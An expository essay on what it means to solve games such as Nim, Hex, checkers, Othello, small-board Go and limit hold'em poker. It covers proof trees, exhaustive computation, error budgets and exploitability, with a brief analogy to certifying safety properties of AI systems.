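# When strong evidence of optimal play can stand in for proof

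## What it means to solve a game

Solving a game means working out how it ends when neither player makes a mistake, and usually also how to play to reach that result. Researchers have solved tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and checkers. Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go, although computer programs play both far better than any human. Some programs play so well that many people presume their play is perfect or nearly so. The question of how far such a presumption can stand in for a proof also arises when someone has to certify that an AI system will never do a particular harmful thing.

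The easiest games to reason about have two players who take turns and see the whole position, with no dice or shuffled cards. Play always ends, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess, checkers and tic-tac-toe are examples. A strategy for such a game specifies a move for every position in which the player might have to move. A player plays perfectly by always choosing a move that preserves the best result they can still guarantee, and the game value is the result when both players do so.

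To find the value, one starts from the end of the game and works backwards. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the rule in a compact form. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player whose turn it is. If the game is over at p, V(p) is simply the final score. Otherwise

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m,

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because it is then the opponent's turn, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.

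In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game that starts with two heaps of two, written (2,2), is small enough to solve by hand. The order of the heaps makes no difference, so there are only six positions.

| Heaps | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | loses | the opponent has just taken the last counter |
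| (1,0) | wins | take the counter |
| (2,0) | wins | take both counters |
| (1,1) | loses | the only move leaves (1,0), where the opponent wins |
| (2,1) | wins | take one from the larger heap, leaving (1,1) |
| (2,2) | loses | every move leaves (2,1) or (2,0), and the opponent wins both |

So the second player wins from (2,2), by making the heaps equal again after every move of the first player.

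### Three grades of solution

People used to call games "solved" for different kinds of achievement. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has determined the value of the starting position. It is weakly solved when someone has also found a strategy for each player that secures at least that value from the start. It is strongly solved when someone has found such strategies for every legal position, including those that no sensible player would reach. Allis required the strategies to run on "reasonable resources", roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, since a search through every possible game would find the perfect move given enough time.

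Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. A theorem of Ernst Zermelo leaves three possibilities for a game like this: a first-player win, a second-player win or a draw. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) explains how to rule out two of them. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so there are no draws. To rule out a second-player win, the mathematician John Nash used an argument now called strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then put a stone anywhere, pretend it was not there, and follow that strategy as if moving second. The extra stone cannot hurt the first player. If the strategy later requires a stone in that cell, the first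 player already has one there and can play somewhere else, as *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) points out. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible.

The proof takes a few lines and holds for every board size, but it doesn't show which moves to play. Explicit winning strategies exist only for fairly small boards, according to *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026). Even on the 5×5 board, they had to settle a conjecture from 2004 to establish that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee has seven stones. There is also a formal reason to think such strategies are hard to find. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) considers a broad class of games to which Nash's argument applies, including Hex, and proves that finding a good first move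 across that class is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Individual games in the class can still be easy, so the theorem does not settle how hard Hex itself is.

Checkers is weakly solved. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a strategy that never loses with either colour, which makes the game a draw. Someone who has only weakly solved tic-tac-toe is likewise guaranteed a draw, but may miss a win after an opponent's blunder. Tic-tac-toe is in fact strongly solved, and so is two-heap Nim, for which the table above gives the result of every position.

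Takizawa has since proposed a category between weak and strong solutions. A semi-strong solution gives exact values for every position that can arise when one player follows a fixed perfect strategy and the other makes any legal moves. A program needs these values to exploit human mistakes. For Connect Four, a semi-strong solution requires about 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong one.

### All opponents, or the ones who turned up

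*Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem* (2014) defines a winning strategy as one that guarantees a win "for all possible moves of the opponent". Saying that a strategy never loses is likewise a claim about every possible opponent, including those who play strangely. A match record covers only the opponents a player has met and the moves those opponents chose.

In Nim, a player who moves second from (2,2) can win a thousand games in a row by taking the remaining heap, if every opponent opens by taking a whole heap. The same player might respond to (2,1) by taking the heap of two, which lets the opponent take the last counter and win. This mistake would go unnoticed through all thousand wins, until an opponent opened by taking one counter. No number of wins proves that the player never loses, because a single losing reply refutes the claim.

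People have made this error about real games, on much weaker evidence. In 1962 Robert Nealy, a checkers player who advertised himself as a master, lost a single game to a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that the press then called checkers solved, and that researchers who might have worked on it moved to chess. In 1963 Nealy won a match against the program without losing a game.

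Modern playing records are far better, but they still don't prove optimal play. Stratego is a board wargame in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. The program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to one with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, by the program's developers, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), describes its level as "vastly superhuman". That seems fair, but it compares the program only with humans. Twenty games against a champion are good evidence that the program is stronger than the champion, but rather poor evidence that it would withstand an opponent who spent a year looking for one weakness.

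An expert analyst can overlook a reply, just as a player can. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009) computes the values of small Go boards and reports several errors in solutions that human experts had published.

### Why a proof can be smaller than the game

To prove that a player can force a win against any opponent, it is enough to show one good move at each of that player's turns. The proof must still include every legal reply by the opponent, since any of them might prevent the win. This takes much less work than checking every possible game, because the player's alternative moves can be ignored. A proof tree records the player's chosen moves and all of the opponent's legal replies.

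In Nim from (2,2), the second player's proof tree has two branches. If the opponent takes one counter, the second player reduces the heaps to (1,1) and the rest is forced. If the opponent takes a whole heap, the second player takes the other. Treating the heaps as interchangeable, the proof covers two of the game's six lines of play. From (3,3), it covers four of forty.

Suppose every position has b legal moves and every game lasts d moves, counting both players, so there are b^d possible games. A proof tree needs only one move at each of the winning side's turns, which are half the total, so it has about b^(d/2) lines, the square root of the number of games. With ten legal moves per turn and twenty turns, the tree has about 10^10 lines, compared with 10^20 possible games. Schaeffer and Lake applied the same reasoning to checkers in 1996. They estimated that reasonable play might produce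 just under 10^18 positions and concluded that a proof might need as few as 10^9, but added that knowing which 10^9 is the hard part. This square-root estimate assumes that the search always tries the right move first, and real searches do a lot of work that the finished proof does not need. Proving a draw also requires two trees, one for each player, to show that both can get at least a draw.

A sceptic can check a complete proof tree without repeating the search that produced it, by confirming that no legal reply is missing and that every line ends as claimed. A stored proof that someone else can check in this way is a certificate. Takizawa distinguishes it from the file a program consults to play, which needs only values and moves. A certificate must also contain enough information for a third party to verify those values.

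### When the cards are hidden

Proof trees do not carry over directly to poker, where each player holds cards that the other cannot see. If a player bets only on strong hands, the opponent soon learns that a bet means a strong hand. Perfect play therefore has to be partly random, and a strategy gives the probability of each action in each situation, for example a one-in-five chance of bluffing. The game value becomes an average over many games, and even a perfect player will lose many individual hands.

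*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) adapts Allis's grades to this setting. The counterpart of perfect play is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can earn more on average by switching alone. When one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same average result, called the game value. Computing this value solves the game ultra-weakly, and computing an equilibrium strategy solves it weakly. Strong solutions have no counterpart here, because positions later in the game don't have a single value of their own.

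To measure how far a strategy is from perfect, one pits it against the opponent who would hurt it most. The best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that does as well as possible against it, given full knowledge of it. Exploitability is how much less than the game value the strategy then earns on average:

exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ), with the minimum over all opposing strategies τ.

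Here σ is the strategy being examined, v is the game value for the player using it, and u(σ, τ) is that player's average payoff against τ. The best response to σ is the τ that minimizes u(σ, τ).

In rock-paper-scissors played for one coin, for example, the game value is zero. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is always to play paper, which wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. The player loses a quarter of a coin per game on average, so the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces it to zero.

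The minimum over τ covers all opponents at once, as "every legal reply" does in a proof tree. Results at the table are a much weaker guide here than in checkers. A lost hand doesn't show that a strategy is flawed, since perfect strategies also lose hands. A flawed strategy can also come out ahead by luck, and Bowling and colleagues note that even its worst-case opponent has no guarantee of being ahead after any finite number of hands. They therefore calculated exploitability directly, and on that basis called a two-player form of poker "essentially" solved.

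### From opponents to inputs

A safety property is a statement that a system never does a specified thing on any input within a stated range. An example is "This coding agent never deletes a file outside its own folder, whatever text it receives". This claim has the same form as "this strategy never loses", with inputs in place of the opponent's replies. A single input that leads the agent to delete the wrong file refutes it, but a million harmless test runs do not prove it. The rules of checkers determine which replies are legal, whereas for an AI system somebody has to write a specification of the range of inputs and the forbidden behaviour, and a proof covers only what is in that specification.

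Evidence for claims of this form varies widely in how many opponents or inputs it covers. Exhaustive computation covers all of them, directly or through a proof tree. An exact calculation of exploitability also covers every opponent and gives the worst average loss. Deep search follows the possible replies many moves ahead and then relies on an estimate. Schaeffer and Lake knew of a class of checkers positions that a search fifty moves deep still misjudged. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a study of game-playing networks built by hand, checks small games at every position but can offer only statistics for two games on their standard boards, because nobody has solved them. Match records cover only the games played. Deliberate attacks also cover only a sample, but an adversary chooses it by searching for the inputs on which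 the system does worst, so a few attempts may reveal a flaw that thousands of ordinary games would miss.

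## Proof by exhaustive computation and what it takes on trust

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many for any computer to examine one by one. The team that proved the game a draw in 2007 solved every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached one of those positions. The result covers every legal reply, but no human could read it through. Anyone who accepts it is trusting that the programs worked as intended, on computers that ran on and off for eighteen years.

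### Checkers from both ends

The backward half used retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works back, as in the Nim table. Unlike Nim, checkers can go on forever, because kings can move backwards as well as forwards and so repeat positions. The program therefore goes through a set of positions repeatedly, on each pass marking the wins and losses that follow from positions it has already marked. When a whole pass marks nothing new, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

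Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004), in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, explain how they split up the computation. A captured piece never returns, so they could solve all the nine-piece positions before starting on those with ten. Ordinary checkers only move forward, so they could also solve the positions in which the leading checker was far up the board before those in which it was further back. This divided the 8.6 trillion positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices. The largest slice, counted with its mirror image, had 171 billion positions, and a slice could need a hundred passes or more. The finished databases give the result of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and take up 237 gigabytes.

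The forward half had a manager and many solvers. The manager kept the proof tree built so far, chose the positions that seemed most useful to settle next, and sent them to the solvers, which ran on about 50 computers during the final year. A solver first used Chinook, the team's championship program, to get a rough score. If that did not settle the position, it ran a second search, designed to produce proofs, for up to 100 seconds. A line of play was usually finished once it got down to ten pieces, because the databases supplied the answer. Checkers suits this approach because a player who can capture must do so, and pieces disappear quickly.

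The rough scores decided only the order of the work. The manager first treated any large enough advantage as a win to build a provisional proof. It then raised the threshold and added whatever work the change required, until only real wins counted. In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues started at 125 points for the White Doctor, the first opening they solved, and went up in steps of five, with one checker worth 100. Most of the effort went into turning likely results into proven ones, even in positions that human experts considered over. The losing side can delay the end with terrible moves, such as giving away a checker for nothing, and a proof has to cover those too.

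The team did not need the exact value of every opening. Black has seven possible first moves. After one of them, 09-13 in the standard numbering of the squares, White has seven replies. The team proved that one reply leads to a draw and that Black gets at least a draw against the other six, so 09-13 is a draw. They then only had to show that none of Black's other first moves wins. The full proof required 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

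*Checkers Is Solved* puts the forward search at about 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of all the positions in the game. The stored tree holds about 10^7 of these, each standing for a search of another 10^7. The team kept only the top of the proof tree because storing every line as far as the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a user follows a line past the edge of the stored tree, a solver recomputes the rest in about two minutes. The stored tree is therefore not a complete certificate, since a sceptic has to trust the solver or write a new one.

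### How the checkers team guarded against errors

Verification took about 40 per cent of the time spent on each database slice, more than any other stage. A quick check that the values within a slice agreed with one another would have missed some errors in values taken from other slices. The team checked those values too, using the final compressed files.

A repetition counts as a draw in checkers, so the value a search finds for a position may depend on the moves that led there. That value may be wrong if the program stores it and reuses it when the position comes up by another route. The manager therefore did not save any value that might depend on a repetition.

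Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, survey the errors found in endgame databases. They report that the checkers team compared its databases with those of a completely independent project and found errors in both. The team also ran into faults in processors, memory and disks, and into compilers that used 32-bit arithmetic in the middle of 64-bit calculations.

The 2007 paper argues that any remaining error probably doesn't change the result, because the chance that a wrong value forty moves from the start would carry back and do so is "vanishingly small". This seems right for isolated accidents, since a player who loses one good move often has another. But the argument gives better support for the claim that checkers is a draw than for the claim that the proof is complete, because a wrong value leaves a gap in the proof even if the result is correct. The argument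 is also weaker for bugs, which can repeat the same mistake in many places. Hurd and Haworth describe a chess program that failed to record some positions as already lost by checkmate. The fault affected seven tables of four-piece endings and 35 of five-piece endings, then many six-piece tables, before someone spotted it.

### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any line of opposing discs caught between the new disc and another of their own. The game has roughly 10^28 positions. The board fills up during play instead of emptying, so there are far too many endgames for databases like those for checkers. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used forward search throughout and announced that perfect play ends in a draw.

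A game starts with 60 empty squares. After ten moves, 50 are left, and there are about 2.96 million different positions, counting mirror images and rotations as the same. Takizawa had Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, evaluate each position for ten seconds, or longer if it looked close to a draw. Another program used these scores to choose 2,587 positions and predict the result of each. If every prediction was correct, the whole game had to be a draw.

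To prove a prediction, the program looked 14 moves further ahead, to positions with 36 empty squares, and again used estimates to choose which ones to solve to show whether the prediction was correct. Edax then searched those positions to the end of the game. Where its result contradicted the estimate, the program chose more positions and tried again, until there were none left to solve. All 2,587 predictions were correct. To prove them, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process.

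Much of this work went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost, as in checkers, and some of these took Edax a long time. The predictions were very good, but Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates contain large systematic errors for positions that rarely come up in real games. The paper concludes that nobody can claim a solution while leaving out the positions whose estimated score is beyond some threshold.

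The proof also depends on Edax being correct. Edax searches a position several times, going deeper each time, and uses earlier searches to decide which moves to try first in later ones. Takizawa made two changes to speed up long searches. One made the shallow searches look for the best move instead of stopping at any move that was good enough. The other made Edax ignore stored results from very shallow searches when ordering moves. Neither should affect the final answer. In the computer-chess forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023), one participant doubted whether the first change was safe. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it, explaining that the last search, which decides the result, still used the same bounds. Delorme had also tested Edax on thousands of positions and was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct. His judgment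 is useful evidence because he knows the program best, but neither it nor his tests prove that Edax is correct, and all 1.5 billion solved positions depend on Edax.

Takizawa's program, which never loses if the proof is right, looks up its moves in a table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest. Allis's definition of a weak solution requires a strategy to run on reasonable resources. Because Edax needs a lot of computation for some positions with about 36 empty squares, Takizawa describes the achievement as "just above the criteria".

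Nobody appears to have replicated the result, although the code and data are public. In November 2023, Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* pointed out that the result had not yet been independently verified or refereed. A Japanese explainer, Yamana's *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), gave the same warning.

The computing time required may be part of the reason. At the search speed Takizawa reports, the whole computation would take about 1,300 years on one 3 GHz processor core, or eight months on 2,000 cores. A partial check would be much quicker, since the average position with 36 empty squares takes about half a minute and one core could recheck some 3,000 of them in a day. This would probably expose a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. For the smaller 6×6 board, Takizawa has since released a certificate of about 43 billion positions.

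### A Go board with two values

In Go, players place stones on the points of a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Without a restriction, they could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The basic ko rule forbids a player from immediately undoing a single-stone capture. A stricter rule, positional superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The Chinese rules as written include superko, and programs commonly play by it. But the best-known values for small boards come from MIGOS, the solver that van der Werf and Winands used, which combined basic ko with special conventions for repeated positions.

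Superko makes solving much harder. Whether a move is legal depends on every position since the start of the game, so a result stored for a position reached by one route may be wrong when the same position is reached by another. The checkers team faced the same problem in a milder form. On the 4×4 board, a closely related superko rule raised MIGOS's solving time from 3.3 seconds to 1.1 hours.

Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a way to reuse most stored results safely. Suppose the program has proved that Black wins from some position, and the same position then comes up by a different route. If one of Black's moves in the proof would recreate a position from the new route, superko forbids it and the proof fails. But if superko forbids one of White's moves, White has fewer options and Black still wins. The program therefore only has to compare the new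 route with the positions that the winner creates. For the result to be reused, the new route must also not allow the loser any move that the old one had ruled out, and the winner must not have lost stones on points that the proof counts as safe territory. On the 3×7 board, this method reduced the work by a factor of about 6,000.

The solver Sanko established the first superko values for 23 boards, including 11 that nobody had solved under any rules. Each value normally takes two proofs, one that Black can win by at least that margin and one that White can prevent anything larger. Where both values exist, the superko value matches the basic-ko value on every board except 2×2 and 4×7. Researchers already knew about the 2×2 difference.

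Under MIGOS's rules, Black captures everything on the 4×7 board and wins by 28 points. Under superko, Black wins by only 12. To find out why, Kharma and Schintke replayed the 31-move game that van der Werf and Winands had published as optimal play. Every move is legal under superko, and the game still ends with Black owning the whole board. But after move 25, White has a better reply than the published one: playing at G2 holds Black to a win by 3.

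If Black then attacks in the natural way, White eventually captures in the corner. Black can't recapture, because that would repeat an earlier position, which superko forbids. Placing a stone anywhere else would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under MIGOS's rules, Black's pass lifts the ban on recapturing and the game continues, so Black retakes the corner and captures the whole group. Under superko, Black does better by leaving the published line earlier, which is why the empty board is worth 12 points and not 3.

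Both searches were correct, but they solved games with different rules for how a pass affects a ban on recapturing and how many passes end the game. Those differences changed the result by 16 points on a board with 28 intersections. Checking MIGOS's proof more carefully would not have revealed this, because the proof was correct for the rules it used. Checking a proof about an AI system can likewise miss a difference between its specification and the conditions of use.

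### The error budget

Apart from the choice of rules, Kharma and Schintke consider three ways a reported value could be wrong: an accidental match between two stored results, a hardware fault or a bug.

To look for bugs, they compared Sanko with slower and simpler programs. They solved 10,808 positions from small boards and 28,033 from larger ones with both Sanko and a version that reuses a result only when the earlier history is identical. They ran another 31,622 tests at the exact scores where one of Sanko's shortcuts declares a winner, because a mistake in the shortcut is most likely to show there. On three tiny boards, they checked 7,538 positions by brute force. None of these roughly 78,000 comparisons produced a mismatch.

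Accidental matches can occur because Sanko identifies some stored results by a hash, a short number computed from a longer description, and two different descriptions can have the same hash. When a result holds only for one particular route, Sanko uses two independent 64-bit hashes for its history, so the chance of a false match is 1 in 2^128 for each comparison. It is more likely that two parts of the program write to the same place in memory at once and leave a mixture of two results. A second hash catches nearly all such mixtures. On generous assumptions, the chance that any went undetected in 187 runs is about 1 in 10^12.

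Even then, the error would matter only if it changed the final answer. To test how often this happens, Kharma and Schintke injected 90,883 faults into about 23,000 test searches. Only one fault changed a result. It was among the 28,623 that reversed the winner of a stored proof, while the other 62,260 imitated false matches. This supports the checkers team's view that isolated errors rarely matter, although the tests used benchmark positions rather than the full proofs. Combining these rates with the hash calculation gives a risk of at most 2 in 10^16 that hashing made any of the reported values wrong.

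| Source of error | Estimated risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing, all runs together | at most 2 × 10^−16 | calculation and injected faults |
| Silent processor error in a 20-hour run | about 2 × 10^−6 | an IBM design target, which real processors often miss |
| Running on a machine with a defective core | about 10^−3 | a few such cores per several thousand machines |
| Bug in the solver | no figure | about 78,000 comparisons without a mismatch |

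A silent processor error is a wrong result that the machine does not report. The table gives only the chance of such a fault, and most faults would probably leave the answer unchanged. Even so, the hardware risks are many orders of magnitude larger than the hashing risk, and bugs may well be a larger risk still. *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014), which reports the solution of another board game, also rates undetected hardware errors as less likely than software errors.

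Kharma and Schintke defend against hardware faults and bugs mainly by repetition, and they note that each value rests on two independent proofs. But the two proofs establish different halves of the claim, so an error in either can make the value wrong. Comparing them reveals only bugs bad enough to make them contradict each other. Repeating a run, as was done to confirm the lower bounds for 5×5 and 4×7, protects better against a temporary hardware fault but does little against a bug, because the same program would make the same mistake again. Tests against simpler programs are better at catching bugs, but those programs are slow, so the tests have to use positions that are fairly easy to solve and could miss a bug that appears only in very long searches.

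### Solutions checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only after checking every step against the rules of logic. The checking code is small, typically a few hundred lines, so there is much less to trust than in an ordinary solver. Hurd and Haworth describe an experiment that used one such program, HOL4, to build tables of chess endings with four pieces and no pawns.

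The experiment began with the laws of chess, apart from pawns and castling, written as about 60 logical definitions. One definition limits a rook to moves between different squares in the same row or column, and another prevents it from jumping over pieces. HOL4 then proved which positions are checkmate, which are one move from a forced checkmate, which are two moves away, and so on. The numbers agreed with those in the widely used tables that Eugene Nalimov had built with an ordinary program.

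The method covers only a small part of chess because it has to store large sets of positions in a compressed logical form, and the sets for bigger endings do not compress well enough. Proving once that a table-building program is correct, and then running it, would be more practical. Hurd and Haworth thought this was the most promising way to get verified tables of a realistic size, but at the time they considered it too laborious for anything less than critical infrastructure.

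Occasionally a proof is small enough for a person to check. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that a form of chess on a 5×5 board is a draw, and gives a strategy by which each side can force at least a draw, which a patient reader can check by hand.

### What a computed proof leaves to trust

Someone who accepts a computed proof still has to trust the rules, the reasoning, the code, the hardware, and the claim that others could reproduce the result.

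A proof assistant can't check whether its definitions describe the game that people actually play. Ken Thompson assumed in his early table of queen endings that a pawn always promotes to a queen, and a later researcher reported this assumption as an error. Ordinary words in a definition can also be misread. Hurd and Haworth recall a British computer company that defined a processor instruction as "loop while predicate is TRUE". In the north of England, where the company was making the processor, "while" commonly means "until", a problem that Haworth and few others noticed in time.

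The reasoning includes every argument for skipping a move or ending a search early. Under basic ko, a player never gains by filling their own eyes, the protected empty points that keep their stones alive. Sanko therefore leaves out most such moves at first for the side whose win it is trying to prove. But under superko on the 1×12 board, Black can win by 2 points only with the help of such a move, which sacrifices three stones. Counting a failed search as a win for the opponent would therefore have given the wrong value. Kharma and Schintke had allowed for this, so Sanko returns "unknown" when a search with the shortcut fails, and they then repeat the search with every move included.

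For the code, the best protection is a second program that shares nothing with the first. Nalimov ran a separate check on each chess table. It caught faulty tables, but it shared 80 per cent of its code with the program that built them, so the two could contain the same errors. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a separate verifier that went through every position and compared its value with those of the positions that could follow. A well-tested general solver doesn't remove the problem. In *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions*, Takizawa used such a solver to prove that no position in a real game offers more than 33 moves. The result depends on the solver and the code that translated Othello into logical formulas, and Takizawa lists the lack of formal verification as a limitation.

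Hardware errors are easier to guard against, because temporary faults are unlikely to recur in the same place. Takizawa ran nearly all of the Othello computation on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors. The checkers team added checksums to its disk files so that a damaged block could not spread unnoticed. A second run on a different machine also guards against a permanently defective processor.

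Reproducibility lets other people test everything else on the list. Kharma and Schintke found no public release of the code or proof data for MIGOS. The first program to solve 5×5 Go under superko is public only in a minimal version that handles boards up to 3×3. Readers had to take those values on trust, and Kharma and Schintke had to solve 4×7 from scratch to find its value under superko. They have released Sanko's source code with the command and outcome of every run behind their values. Their proofs are still not certificates, because a proof under superko depends on how each position was reached, and nobody has yet found a way to record this in a form that others can check separately. A sceptic has to run the solver again, which takes about 55 minutes on a 192-thread machine for the two 4×7 proofs.

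## Measuring the worst-case loss of a poker program

Poker programs approach perfect play without reaching it, so calling a poker game solved requires a standard for how close is close enough, whereas a checkers strategy either can lose or cannot. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues set a numerical standard for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and announced a strategy that met it.

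In hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of every bet and the number of raises. Before the deal, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the dealer puts in half as much. Each deal counts as one game, and the players swap positions after it. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per game, or mbb/g. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of the two forced bets. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g.

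### A lifetime at the table

Bowling and colleagues imagined the worst possible opponent, who plays the best response to the strategy and never makes a mistake. This opponent plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which comes to about 61 million games. Luck makes the result of a single game vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Averaging over n games divides this by √n. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in twenty, so the threshold is

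1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb/g.

If a strategy's exploitability is below this threshold, even the opponent who exploits it best has at least a 5 per cent chance of being behind after a 70-year lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved when someone has a strategy this good. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. By the same arithmetic, its most effective opponent would have about a 6 per cent chance of being behind.

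The lifetime standard is a convention. A thousand opponents playing at once would play 61 million games in under four weeks. But the figure of 0.986 does not depend on the convention, so a reader with a stricter standard can still use it.

Bowling and colleagues found the strategy by having the program play against itself, using an algorithm called CFR+. For each decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy's actual choices, and favours the actions with the largest positive totals. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the algorithm can choose an action that looked bad earlier as soon as it proves useful. The computation made 1,579 passes through the whole game and took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

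Older versions of the algorithm average the strategies from all the passes, because the theory guarantees that this average will approach perfect play. Bowling and colleagues used the latest strategy instead, because they had seen it do well in practice. This shortcut does not weaken their result. Without playing any matches, they computed the best response to the finished strategy over the whole game, which gives its exploitability regardless of how they found it.

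The calculation also bounds the value of the game. As the dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent. It loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average when the opponent deals. With perfect play on both sides, the dealer therefore wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g on average, which proves the common belief that dealing is an advantage.

### Computing the best response

A best-response calculation works backward from the end of the game, as the solution of Nim does. But in poker the responder cannot see the opponent's cards, so it has to choose one action for all the hands the opponent might hold. Because the responder knows the opponent's strategy, it can calculate how likely each hand is.

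Suppose the responder holds a king, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. The opponent's strategy is to bet one chip into a pot of two with every ace and half of its queens. After a bet, the opponent has the ace two times in three. Calling costs one chip and could win three, so on average it earns 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a chip, and the responder should call. If the opponent bet with only one queen in five, calling would lose a third of a chip, and the responder should fold. Computing a full best response means repeating this calculation at every decision in the game.

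Calculating exploitability from the result requires the game value, which nobody knew for hold'em. But the players swap positions, so the value of a pair of games is zero, and exploitability is the average of what the best response wins as dealer and what it wins in the other position.

Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, so a program that visited each one once, at three billion per second, would need ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut the time to about a day, without approximation, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

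Much of the saving came from organising the calculation around the bets and shared cards, which an onlooker could see. In each such situation, the program looks up the strategy's probabilities for all its possible hands, up to 1,326 of them, and uses them for every hand the responder might hold. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. When the players show their cards, the program sorts the hands by strength, adds up the probabilities of the weaker and stronger hands, and corrects for pairs of hands that would need the same card. This is 7.7 times faster than comparing every hand with every other. Treating the suits as interchangeable wherever they make no difference shrank the remaining tree by a factor of 21.5. The rest of the work was split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which 72 processors could finish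 in just over a day.

The answer still depends on correct code, as it does for checkers. One check came from a poker forum, where someone had already worked out the exploitability of a player who always raises. The new program gave the same figure.

### Close matches between very different programs

Researchers had entered programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006. They could see which programs won, but not how much each would lose to the opponent best able to beat it. Johanson and colleagues calculated that loss for seven entrants from 2010.

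| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first in the competition, and it beat each of the three programs above it in the table by 7 mbb/g or less. Yet its exploitability was more than twice that of either version of Hyperborean. PULPO lost only 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper, although the worst-case opponent would win 399 mbb/g from it. PULPO also won the part of the competition that rewarded programs for winning as much as possible from the other entrants.

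Playing against a nearly perfect program reveals little more. Bowling and colleagues matched Cepheus against older programs, most of them from the University of Alberta, where Cepheus was also developed.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
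| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 is the most exploitable program in the table, but it lost less to Cepheus than any of its predecessors did. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them model it in more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. The added detail helped in ordinary play, which did not expose the program's worst-case weakness.

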